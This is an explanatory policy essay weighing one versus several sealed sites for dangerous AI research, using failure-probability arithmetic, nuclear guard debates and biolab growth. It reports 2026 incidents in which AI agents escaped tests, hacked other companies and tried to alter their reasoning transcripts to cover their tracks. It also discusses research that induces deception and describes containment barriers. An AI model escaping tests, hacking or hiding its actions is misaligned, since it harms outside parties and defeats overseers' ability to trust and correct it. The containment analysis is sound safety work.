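# One, a few or many: how many secure sites should do dangerous AI research?

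## What is a sealed AI research site, and what is being counted?

A sealed AI research site is a facility in which guarded, inspected barriers separate the people, networks, hardware and results from the outside world. The idea borrows from maximum-containment biology and nuclear weapons laboratories. Its supporters want to confine only dangerous AI research to these sites, meaning work on systems that could cause mass harm if the system, its weights or the findings got out. Most AI research could carry on as before. Somebody has to decide how many sites there should be for the dangerous research. Some proposals would put all of this dangerous research into a single world project. At present, each large AI company works in its own buildings under its own rules.

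Model weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model. A company produces them by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a program that gradually adjusts the numbers to improve the output. This is expensive, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing. Anyone who copies it can run the model on their own machines, remove its safeguards and pass it on. The original stays in place, so there is no missing file to reveal the theft.

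Four considerations affect how many sites there should be, and they favor different answers. A single site can burn down, fall into the wrong hands or make an error that nobody inside notices. The usual remedy is redundancy, which means having more than one site able to do the same work, so that losing one doesn't end it. But each additional site is another place where a thief could steal something or a system could escape, which raises the risk of proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more places, people or states. Separate sites may also try a wider variety of approaches to the same problem. If they compete, though, they may feel race pressure, the incentive to cut safety work to finish before a rival.

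### What makes some AI research dangerous

Companies do some of their most dangerous work to make AI safer. The safeguards on a model sold to the public include training to refuse certain requests, monitoring, and classifiers, which are smaller programs that scan requests and answers and block the harmful ones. Testers have to switch these safeguards off to find out how well the model could break into a computer network or help someone make a pathogen more lethal. Otherwise, the test would mostly measure the safeguards. During the test, the model can use its full abilities with little to stop it.

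*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a briefing at which Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, said companies often run their most powerful models internally in this condition. Chan said that running with "cyber safeguards off" was potentially a factor in recent incidents, but he didn't point to a specific one. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) got out of tests run by OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked other companies. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in its tests, and Anthropic said the models in its tests lacked the monitoring it uses on public versions.

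The danger from AI's cyber capability is already on record, while the danger from its biological capability is more of a forecast. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models, the most capable of their time, pose real risks to cybersecurity, and that biological risks "may soon follow". Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and published the essay alongside the company's legislative proposal, so readers may want to discount the forecast somewhat. Still, it would be odd to wait for proof, because that would mean waiting until a model can help make a biological weapon.

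Researchers also study models that deceive the people overseeing them. Manning said that the agents in one of the 2026 incidents had tried to "cover their tracks" and to modify their reasoning transcripts, the notes a model writes as it works, which overseers read to see what it is doing. According to Chan, the AI tools that investigators used to go through the agents' records were "super, super unreliable". To learn how to catch deception, researchers have to produce it under observation, either by putting a model in a situation where deception helps it or by training one to deceive. Nobody can then trust the model's account of itself, so reading what it wrote, the easiest check available, is no longer enough to establish much.

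Dangerous research also includes using AI to build stronger AI. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI models already produce most of the code at major AI companies. If models also took over the rest of the research, including choosing experiments and interpreting results, each generation could speed up the making of the next. Chan is the lead author of a September 2026 paper on that possibility, and his coauthors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic cofounder. Gioino points out that the paper concerns a future risk. Such work is a candidate for sealing because the newest model may be far more capable than the last one anybody tested, and because the method that produced it might fit into a few pages and would let a rival do the same.

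A research finding can be dangerous even if no model leaves the site. By early December 2026, AI companies had made discoveries that bear on the security of cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The US government judged that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Even so, a discovery of this kind gives a company knowledge to guard, in addition to its machines and model weights.

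### What the seal has to do

A seal has to keep thieves out and keep systems and findings in, and these jobs call for different barriers.

A site needs roughly the same protection against theft as any secure government laboratory: guards, vetted staff, encrypted storage, and hardware from suppliers it has reason to trust. The thief might be a foreign intelligence service working remotely or an employee in debt. Either needs to succeed only once, because nobody can take back a file after it has been copied.

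Keeping a system in is a stranger task because, unlike a virus in a freezer, an AI agent may well try to get past the limits of its test if that would help it finish its task. The standard barrier is an air gap, meaning that the site's computers have no network connection to the outside, plus a narrow, inspected route for anything that must cross.

An air gap does little to keep findings inside a site, because they can leave in an email, in a published paper or with a researcher who takes a job elsewhere. Reviewing papers before publication and limiting who learns what both help, but they make it harder for scientists to check each other's work. Outside inspectors are the main assurance that a seal holds, but each one is another person who could take something out of the site.

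Keeping a model in a sealed site is also hard to reconcile with selling access to it. AI companies earn money by running their models in large commercial data centres and letting customers use them over the internet. A sealed site could hold a model before its release, or a model too dangerous to release. But once a company loads the same weights into its commercial data centres, the sealed site protects only one of many copies, and a thief will go for the least protected one.

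### Four things that "how many" can count

People arguing about the number of sites may be counting buildings, organisations, copies of the model weights, or sovereign states with a site on their territory. These counts can differ. For example, a single company could run the same model in five data centres, four in the United States and one in Norway. Three rival companies, each with its own model, could also share one guarded compound in Nevada.

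| What one counts | One company, five data centres | Three companies, one compound |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings or compounds | 5 | 1 |
| Organisations | 1 | 3 |
| Copies of model weights | at least 5, all of one model | at least 3, one for each model |
| Sovereign states | 2 | 1 |

The first arrangement has more sites if we count buildings, but the second has more if we count organisations. What to count depends on the danger in question. A fire or a missile destroys buildings, so the single company would probably survive one, but the three companies might not. If management makes a bad decision, all five data centres would carry it out, while in the compound the two other managements might decide otherwise. For theft, the number of copies matters most. For seizure by a government or a change in the law, the number of states matters, and the three companies in Nevada all answer to the same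 one.

The figures for copies are minimums because every group of chips that runs a model loads the weights into its own memory, and companies also keep backups. A backup provides only partial redundancy because it preserves the model but not the researchers, computing power and know-how needed to continue the work if the laboratory is lost. A second site can replace the first only if it has all of these.

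Strictly, a site is whatever one seal encloses, so the compound is one site and the five data centres are five. This definition is less clear where the seal is partly digital. If the company links its data centres by a private network, each has its own fence and guardhouse, but all five share one network boundary. An intruder who gets through that boundary in Norway may be able to reach the machines in the other four data centres.

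Much of the existing writing counts organisations. For example, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is a self-described rough research note on whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do. A "project" there means an organisation, wherever its buildings are. A merger would leave fewer security systems that could fail, but Forethought observes that the number of people and buildings to protect depends on total size, so a merged project that grew large enough could have more to defend than the separate projects combined. An argument for a single organisation therefore doesn't by itself support a single building, or vice versa.

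### Where things stand in December 2026

Several competing private companies do dangerous AI research and hold unreleased models, and no site has an exclusive mandate for this work. The closest thing to an official list of the American companies is the signatories of a September 2026 accord with the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and describes a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls. Accounts from December list SpaceX in place of xAI. Nvidia mainly makes chips, so six is a generous count of the organisations at the American frontier. All six have their headquarters in the United States, though Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has its own in London. China also has developers, none of which signed. The companies have many buildings and many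 copies of their model weights, and the accord doesn't limit the number of either.

Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the US Commerce Department runs a voluntary review process and has used it for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is the body best placed to change the arrangement. An executive order of 29 September, described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence", and Trump now uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind, though "superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force, and its other leaders come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the Office of Personnel Management. The group reports to Trump and his chief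 of staff, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to determine the federal government's responsibility, according to a Wall Street Journal passage in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). Clayton also told the Journal that the Force would prevent overregulation that stifles innovation, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The 120 days began on 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter at its first meeting, and end around 12 February 2027. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the members also agreed at that meeting to ask the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications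 (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), and "model control and accountability".

The Force also divided its work among three committees, on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and responsibility. The first bears most directly on containment. Its leader, the Pentagon official Emil Michael, is to work out how companies should warn the government early about "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to the White House account in Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

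None of these published tasks covers how many sites should do dangerous research, or where. The question could still come up under "model control" or the federal government's responsibility. But the Force looks unlikely to recommend moving the companies' riskiest work into one place. Curi describes Michael and David Sacks, whom the Force chose to lead a risk study, as wary of regulation that would reduce competition among frontier companies, and a single site could reduce it. Scott Kupor, another of the leaders, suggested that the Force might divide AI regulation among several federal agencies, though it was too early to know what the group would recommend.

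Meanwhile the Force is working with the companies as they are. On 3 December its officials met the six signatories and agreed deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. The controls are meant "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post. This covers one half of sealing a site, which is containing the models inside it. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Because the standards are internal, the six companies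 could have six different sets of them by February.

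## How do the risks change as sites are added?

It takes only one failed site for a dangerous system, its weights or a finding to get out (a release), whereas the research stops altogether only if every site fails.

### Two formulas and an example

Let p be the chance that a site has a release in a given year, so the chance that it has none is 1 − p. If the sites are independent, meaning that a release at one doesn't change the odds at the others, the chance that none of the n sites has a release is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one release is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. Over several years, the exponent is the number of site-years, which is 30 for three sites running for ten years.

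In *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, Klotz and Sylvester (2014) applied this formula to laboratories that might make bird flu transmissible between mammals. They assumed ten laboratories working for ten years. An escape rate of 0.2% per laboratory per year gave an 18% chance of at least one escape, and a worst-case rate of 2.4% gave 91%. They wanted a ban on the experiments, and their rates are debatable, but the formula is standard.

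The opposite danger is that all the sites stop work in the same year. If each site has a probability q of stopping in a given year, whether because of a fire, an attack, a closure or anything else, and the sites are independent, the probability that all n stop that year is q^n.

Nobody has measured p or q for sealed AI sites, so the figures below are illustrative. They use yearly values of 1% for p and 5% for q. The last column drops the assumption of independence, as explained further down.

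| Sites | At least one release in ten years | All sites lost in one year, if independent | All sites lost in one year, if a tenth of failures have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.25% | 0.70% |
| 3 | 26% | 0.0125% | 0.51% |
| 10 | 63% | about 1 in 10 trillion | 0.50% |

If the sites are independent, going from one to three multiplies the ten-year risk of a release by less than three and divides the yearly risk of losing everything by 400. Whether this trade-off is as good as it looks depends on two conditions that are easy to overlook.

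One is repair. The yearly figure assumes that somebody replaces a lost site before the next year begins. With prompt replacement, the chance of losing all three at once is about 0.12% over ten years. If nobody ever replaces a lost site, the chance that all three are gone by the end of the decade is 6.5%, about fifty times higher. Brooker (2019), an engineer writing about replicated computer systems, gives four rules for deciding whether redundancy helps, one of which is that the system must be able to return to full redundancy. The others are that it must be able to run with a part missing, must reliably detect which parts are healthy, and must gain more from the redundancy than it loses from the added complexity. An AI site could take years to replace if the chips are scarce and the people who knew how to run it are dead or have left.

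The other condition is independence, and it is where most of the trouble lies.

### Failures with a shared cause

Engineers like multiplying failure probabilities because it yields figures that no test could establish. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) points out that American regulators want safety-critical parts of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use. No laboratory can run a part for that long. But if two independent parts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, engineers can multiply these to get a 1 in 100 million chance that both fail, without further testing. That figure is reliable only if the parts really are independent.

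Downer's examples show how that claim can fail. In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew through volcanic ash and all four engines stopped, an event the industry had thought so improbable that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. (The engines restarted below the cloud.) In 1996 the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 produced a number too large for it to handle and passed control to its backup. The backup was identical, so it made the same error within milliseconds, and the rocket broke up. An identical backup can help when a wire comes loose in one computer, but not when both run the same faulty software.

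These are common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts at once. The simplest way to put them into the arithmetic is the beta factor, written β, which is the fraction of a site's failures that come from a cause striking every site together. With q at 5% and β at one tenth, the calculation for three sites is:

- Shared causes: 0.1 × 5% = 0.5% a year, and these take out all three sites.
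- Separate causes: 0.9 × 5% = 4.5% a year for each site, so all three fail separately with probability 0.045³, or about 0.009%.
- Total: about 0.51% a year.

That is forty times the figure for independent sites, and almost all of it comes from shared causes. Adding more sites barely helps, because with a β of 10% no number of them gets the risk below 0.5%. Making the sites less alike does help. Two sites with a β of 5% have a 0.48% yearly chance of failing together, slightly lower than three sites with a β of 10%, and there is one fewer place for something to escape from.

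What would β be for AI sites? Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats components as likely to fail together if they are similar in things like mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. Sealed AI sites could easily be similar in all four. They would probably buy chips from the same few suppliers, hire from the same small group of researchers and, if they were in one country, answer to the same government. They might also use the same AI. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that if one or a few AI systems write or defend most software, a single weakness could expose many organisations at once, though it adds that telling the systems to vary their work might be enough to prevent this.

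Putting sites far apart removes some shared causes of failure. In December 2017 a fire at Atlanta's airport disabled both the main power supply and the backup, leaving the airport without power for 11 hours, according to AIChE's *Be Alert for Common-Cause Failures* (2018). Three AI companies in one guarded compound would have the same weakness. But distance doesn't protect against a flaw in a safety method that every site has adopted. According to Dung and Mai's *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), ten AI safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, and 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated.

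A β of 10% is a guess and could be too high or too low. Even the NRC, with decades of reactor records, says its modelling may sometimes overestimate shared failures, and it is still revising how it treats causes that affect more than one reactor unit.

How people use the sites also matters. *Unpacking the Various Meanings of Redundancy* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) distinguishes true redundancy, in which identical units do the same task and one success is enough, from expanded capacity, in which every unit's output is needed. The United States' sixteen armoured divisions at the end of the Second World War were expanded capacity. Three AI sites fully occupied with different projects would be too. If one burned down, the other two could take over its work only by dropping some of their own.

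### What if the sites are unequal, or learn from each other?

The release formula assigns the same risk to every site, however little work happens there. That is wrong if the danger comes from experiments. Suppose three sites share the work that one site did before, and each experiment is as risky as ever. Each site then has a third of the original risk, and the chance of a release over ten years stays at about 10%. If only half of the original risk follows the work and the other half comes with every building (its doors, staff and network), three sites between them have an 18% chance of a release over ten years, and ten sites have a 42% chance.

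The truth for AI is probably a mixture of this kind, but I know of no good way to estimate the proportions, and the question is still unsettled in biology too.

*Gain-of-Function Research* describes some estimates that put the risk of a laboratory-made pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year, and others that put it at 0.05% to 0.6% per worker per year. If risk is counted per worker, one large laboratory is as dangerous as several small ones with the same total staff. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* instead scales risk by the share of research done. It assumes that a quarter of the relevant research happens in the United States and multiplies the American risk by four to get the world's, without counting laboratories.

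Sites also differ in quality, and an average can hide one bad site that accounts for most of the danger. Suppose two sites each have a 0.2% yearly chance of a release, the lower of the two rates from Klotz and Sylvester. Together they have about a 4% chance over ten years. A third site of the same quality raises this to 6%, but a third site at the higher rate, 2.4%, raises it to 25%. The bad site then contributes about six-sevenths of the total risk, so making the two good sites perfect would reduce the total only slightly.

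The weakest site matters even more when the risk is theft, because a thief can choose which site to attack. If every site holds the same model and the thief can make only one attempt, the overall risk equals the risk at the worst-guarded site. Three equally guarded sites are then no worse than one, a better-guarded fourth changes nothing, and a worse-guarded fourth raises the overall risk to its own level. If a spy service can try every site, the risk is closer to what the original formula gives. Either way, the quality of the last site to open deserves more attention than the number of sites. There is some reason to expect that site to be the worst, since the earlier ones will have hired the most experienced people.

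Sites can reduce the added risk by learning from each other. If three sites tell each other about their accidents and near misses, each has three times as much experience to learn from. To cancel the added risk, this learning would have to cut each site's yearly risk by two thirds, from 1% to about 0.33%. A cut of one third would leave the three sites' combined ten-year risk at 18%, compared with 26% with no cut and 10% for one site.

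Sites may not share that much. In CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), a panel recorded at Stanford, the political scientist Scott Sagan said that organisations rarely discuss their embarrassing failures in public, or even in private. He had just visited the Livermore weapons laboratory and was amazed at how few people there knew about its past cases of staff betraying secrets. Sharing also has a drawback. Sites that adopt each other's fixes become more alike, which raises β, and any flaw in a fix spreads to the sites that adopt it.

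Finally, a release needn't become a disaster if someone notices it in time. Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, simulated what happens after a laboratory worker catches a virus resembling the original Covid strain. Without routine testing, the infection grew into an outbreak of at least 50 people in 42% of runs. Weekly testing reduced this to 20%, under optimistic assumptions about accuracy and isolation. Halving the chance of an outbreak does roughly as much good as halving the number of laboratories. Early detection helps less with a stolen file, because the thief can copy it again before anyone starts looking.

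### When is another site worth having?

An extra site is worth having when the expected loss it averts exceeds the expected release harm it adds. Let L be the harm from losing every site and R the harm from a release. For independent sites, going from n to n + 1 is worthwhile if

L × q^n × (1 − q) > R × p × (1 − p)^n.

The left side is the fall in the chance of total loss times how bad that loss would be, and the right side is the rise in the chance of a release times how bad a release would be. An extra site protects only against separate failures, so q becomes (1 − β)q to allow for shared causes. With the illustrative figures and a β of 10%, the yearly balance is as follows.

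| Step | Chance of total loss falls by | Chance of a release rises by | Worth it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 sites | 4.3 points | 0.99 points | a release is less than 4.3 times as bad as total loss |
| 2 to 3 sites | 0.19 points | 0.98 points | total loss is more than 5 times as bad as a release |
| 3 to 4 sites | 0.009 points | 0.97 points | total loss is more than about 110 times as bad as a release |

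Each new site adds about a twentieth of the benefit of the one before, but nearly the same risk. So there can be a good case for a second site, but justifying a third requires a strong view about what matters most, and a fourth is almost impossible to justify by redundancy alone. Other values of p and q would change these thresholds, but the pattern holds as long as q is small. The calculation leaves out money and any benefit from having sites check each other or try different ideas.

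Much then depends on how bad total loss would be compared with a release. Someone who sees total loss as a delay, because backups would preserve the models and people could rebuild, will put L well below R and may not want even a second site. L will be much higher for anyone who fears that a hostile or careless rival would take the lead in the meantime. Seizure fits neither formula well, since whoever seizes one of three sites gets the model while the other two carry on. It should mostly be counted as a release, and extra sites make it easier.

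For a stored file there is a partial way out of the dilemma. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, considered the same problem for cryptographic keys: a single well-guarded copy is the most secure but one accident can destroy it, and every further copy is another thing to steal. His solution was to divide the key into pieces so that a chosen number of them recovers it and any smaller number reveals nothing. For three pieces of which any two suffice, one can picture a random straight line whose height at zero is the secret. Each safe holds one point on the line. Two points fix the line, but a single point is compatible with every possible secret. (Shamir uses whole-number arithmetic with remainders to make this exact.)

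If each safe has a 1% yearly chance of theft and a 5% chance of destruction, and the safes are independent, the owner of three such pieces has about a 0.03% chance of having the secret stolen and a 0.7% chance of losing it. Both risks are lower than with a single safe. This method could protect a backup of model weights, for example by encrypting the file and dividing the key among three countries. It wouldn't work for an ordinary working laboratory, which has to combine the pieces to run the model.

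### Sagan's warning about adding protection

The analysis so far has treated the sites as independent, like separate parts of a machine, but people at different sites react to one another. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the facilities less secure and described three ways it might do so.

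Sagan began with a worse kind of common-mode failure than a β of 10% represents. His example, reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, is the number of engines on a jumbo jet. Another engine can keep the aircraft flying if the rest stop, but it can also explode and destroy the rest. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures do this. If each engine has a 10% chance of failing during a flight, which is absurdly high but makes the effect easy to see, the chance of a crash is 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two, 11.5% with three and 15.1% with four, so two engines are safest. According to Sagan, Boeing used this sort of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines instead of three or more.

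Under the beta factor, extra sites eventually stop helping, but in Sagan's example extra engines do harm, because each could destroy the others. AI sites might resemble the engines if a serious release from one led a frightened government to close them all. If 40% of releases had that effect, the illustrative yearly chance of losing every site would be about 5.4% with one site, 1.5% with two, 1.7% with three and 2.1% with four. On these figures, two sites would be best even for someone who cared only about keeping the research going.

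Adding guards carries a risk like that of the exploding engine, because any recruit might be a traitor who can defeat the honest guards from inside. Sagan's later example is the murder of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984. After a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists, there were threats against her life, and her security chiefs considered restricting the Sikhs in her bodyguard. She refused, and singled out Beant Singh as a guard she trusted. The security chiefs added guards instead. Beant Singh conspired with one of the new men, and the two shot her. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* treats the case as a failure to believe that insiders could be a threat in one's own organisation. That seems a more general lesson than the danger of adding guards, since Beant Singh was already in the bodyguard before the new men arrived.

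Sagan's next mechanism was shirking. Unlike a spare pump, a guard knows about the other guards and may leave the work to them. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this happened in the reviews of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people took part, but the spacecraft crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. A hundred diligent reviewers might have missed the switches too. An economic model in *Redundancy and Reliability* shows that a larger team can be less reliable than a smaller one when its members rely on each other's effort.

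The problem of shirking applies to AI sites only for jobs they share. A laboratory can't rely on another to maintain its locks. But if three laboratories receive the same warning about a flaw in a widely used monitoring tool, each may assume another is investigating it.

The third mechanism was overcompensation, in which people who feel protected take more risks. Sagan mentions research finding that laws requiring childproof caps on aspirin bottles led to more child poisonings, because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986. Each joint of its booster rockets had two rubber O-rings to hold in hot gas, the second as a backup. On the cold night before the launch, engineers at the contractor, Thiokol, worried that the first ring would be slow to seal. Four senior managers at first supported a delay,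 but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. Both rings stiffened in the cold and failed.

Others explain that decision differently. The official inquiry's report stressed the pressure to launch on schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA had gradually come to accept risks as normal as long as nobody could prove them extreme, and that the managers were following the rules. Sagan replied that the managers knew about the cold and discussed it, and that Vaughan doesn't explain why nobody pressed harder for more time or data. The managers' own recollections about the second ring support Sagan's account, but they don't rule out the other two. For example, managers under pressure to launch would have had good reason to find a backup reassuring.

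The director of an AI site could reason the same way. An experiment that might wreck the site looks more acceptable when two other sites could carry on the work, even though those sites would be no help if the experiment caused a release.

Norman adds a fourth problem, which can arise without any extra people. If security gets in the way of the work, the most dedicated workers will get around it by propping open locked doors or writing down long passwords. A researcher who has to wait two days for an inspector to pass a file across an air gap will be tempted to get around security too.

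### Bunn's reply

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed with Sagan that guards aren't independent parts and added to his argument. Facilities that expand their guard forces in a hurry may overwork the guards they have, check recruits less carefully, or hold down pay. Bunn saw some evidence of all three at American nuclear power plants after 2001. But he objected that Sagan had shown only that more guards could make things worse, not that they would at any actual plant.

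More guards can also make each guard more effective. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. With enough colleagues, they might stand and fight. A larger force can also ensure that nobody is alone with something critical, and it can survive a traitor. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the defenders are in serious trouble, but one traitor among twenty guards should make little difference.

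Bunn then showed how much Sagan's result depended on one formula. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective and each extra guard subtracts 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each extra guard. He also tried a milder 5% reduction, and a model in which a lone guard is only 10% effective and each extra guard, up to a total of ten, makes everyone a fifth more effective. These rules give the following effectiveness for the whole force.

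| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 | Start at 10%, multiply by 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |

In Sagan's version, six guards are worthless, which is hard to believe. Bunn notes that many facilities employ large guard forces, so people with experience evidently don't think guards become useless after the first few. This makes the multiplying models more plausible, though it doesn't prove them. Institutional Investor's *Fail Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe* presents the 75% and the 15% as research findings about witnesses who report a crime. Bunn treats them as assumptions and says that no public data show how strong the effect is among guards.

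He also questioned what "effective" means when no enemy is specified. A force that nearly always beats three attackers may lose to ten. Nuclear regulators therefore specify an attack that each facility must be able to defeat, and test the guards using mock attackers and a sophisticated form of laser tag. Bunn proposed using these exercises to find out how the size of a guard force affects its performance. He suggested that independent teams design them, because guards are unlikely to study their own shirking seriously. Thirteen years later, Sagan said their exchange had made both men realise how little good empirical work existed on insider threats.

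Bunn was defending larger guard forces, but his argument doesn't favour more sites. If only twenty suitable guards are available, one site can have all twenty, while four sites get five each, and he thought one traitor among five could be fatal. The same applies to any scarce kind of expert. Extra sites get the benefit he describes only if the supply of trustworthy people grows with them.

### What the simulation supported

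In 2007, Ghaffarzadegan built Sagan's three mechanisms into a computer simulation, described in *How a System Backfires*. The simulation starts with eight guards where ten are needed. Administrators notice the shortfall after a delay and hire more guards until security seems adequate. With all three mechanisms switched off, security rises to the desired level.

Infiltrators, a form of common-mode failure, made the policy backfire. Security rose at first, then fell before reaching its target. The administrators responded by hiring more guards, which let in more infiltrators, and stopped only when they reached their budget limit. Shirking alone wasted money without reducing security, but combined with infiltration it made the decline worse, because the administrators hired more guards to compensate for less effective ones.

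Overcompensation alone didn't cause a backfire, contrary to Sagan's hypothesis. It even softened the effect of infiltration, because managers cut back risky operations when they saw security falling. Over a longer period, however, it did damage, because managers expanded the risky work whenever security looked good, until the guards could only just cope and even a weak enemy became dangerous. The journal version, Ghaffarzadegan (2008), likewise reports support for two of the three hypotheses.

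The simulation offers only weak support for this. It contains no data about real guards, and its main result, that adding guards can backfire, follows from an assumption about supervision. In the model, the organisation can properly supervise ten guards and never learns to supervise more, and the rate of infiltration rises twentyfold when the force grows 20% beyond that limit. When Ghaffarzadegan let the capacity for supervision grow along with the guard force, security reached its target and stayed there.

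This condition is also useful for AI sites, even if the numbers are invented. A government that opens a third site without adding inspectors or vetting staff repeats the policy that failed in the simulation.

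## What happened when maximum-containment biology labs multiplied?

Biosafety level 4 (BSL-4) is the strictest of the four levels for work with pathogens. The number of working BSL-4 laboratories roughly doubled in the decade before 2023, while the laws that govern them lagged behind.

### How a BSL-4 laboratory keeps pathogens in

BSL-4 laboratories handle pathogens such as the Ebola and Lassa viruses, which can pass from person to person, often kill, and usually have no vaccine or treatment. In most of these labs, staff wear airtight suits fed by an air hose. The pressure is higher inside the suit than in the room, so air blows out if the suit tears. Fans keep the pressure inside the building lower than outside, so any leak draws air in, and the exhaust air passes through two fine filters. To leave, a worker takes a chemical shower in the suit, removes it and showers again. Waste goes out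 through a steam steriliser with a door at each end.

King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* found that seven of the 49 maximum-containment laboratories with data use sealed cabinets with built-in gloves instead of suits. About half of maximum-containment laboratories have less floor space than a tennis court.

### From 25 laboratories to 69, or perhaps 110

Of the project's 69 laboratories, 51 were in operation, about double the 25 that The Japan Times (2023) gave for about a decade earlier. Another three were under construction and 15 existed only as plans, so the newspaper's comparison of 69 with 25 overstates the growth. Still, the total had risen by ten since 2021, and the number of countries had risen from 23 to 27.

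According to *Oversight Without Obstruction*, the United States had two maximum-containment (BSL-4) laboratories before 1990, at the army's Fort Detrick and at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. The country added three in the 1990s, and had built or planned ten more within a few years of the attacks of September 2001.

Other counts differ widely from these. A 2025 mapping study by Muluneh and colleagues in the *Journal of Public Health* found 110 BSL-4 laboratories in 34 countries, while the World Health Organization (WHO) has reported only 43. Both figures appear in a review by Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026), *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*. New construction can't explain much of the difference between 69 and 110. Even if every planned laboratory had opened, reaching 110 would have required 41 more in about two years.

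Most of the gap must therefore come from differences in what people count. There is no complete international register and no single definition of maximum containment. King's College London used the criteria in a WHO manual and contacted laboratories to check its list. A looser search could pick up laboratories that merely call themselves BSL-4, or count several rooms in one building separately. Some entries are also in dispute. Garbuglia and colleagues mention a BSL-4 laboratory in Kyrgyzstan, which isn't among the 27 countries on the King's College list.

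Older American figures show how much the number of laboratories depends on the definition. In 2007 and 2008, two counts found 11 and 12 BSL-4 laboratories in the United States, while the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted five. Excluding unfinished or unconfirmed laboratories reduces both higher counts to seven. A treaty that capped the number of sealed AI sites would first need to settle which sites count, or each side could choose the count that suited it.

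A count of BSL-4 laboratories also misses some of the riskiest work. Scientists have done much of the research on dangerous flu strains in "BSL-3+" laboratories, which are level 3 laboratories with extra precautions. This work includes the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic virus and some gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. King's College London located 57 BSL-3+ laboratories and found no international guidance on what the plus sign should mean. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, states have to declare their BSL-4 laboratories but not their BSL-3+ ones.

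Countries disagree about which pathogens belong at which biosafety level. Britain and Germany recommend BSL-4 conditions for diagnosing Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, the United States allows it at BSL-3, and Bulgaria recommends BSL-2. An AI company would have a strong incentive to exploit similar ambiguity by classing a project as ordinary, which would spare it the cost and delay of a sealed site.

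### Why did states build them?

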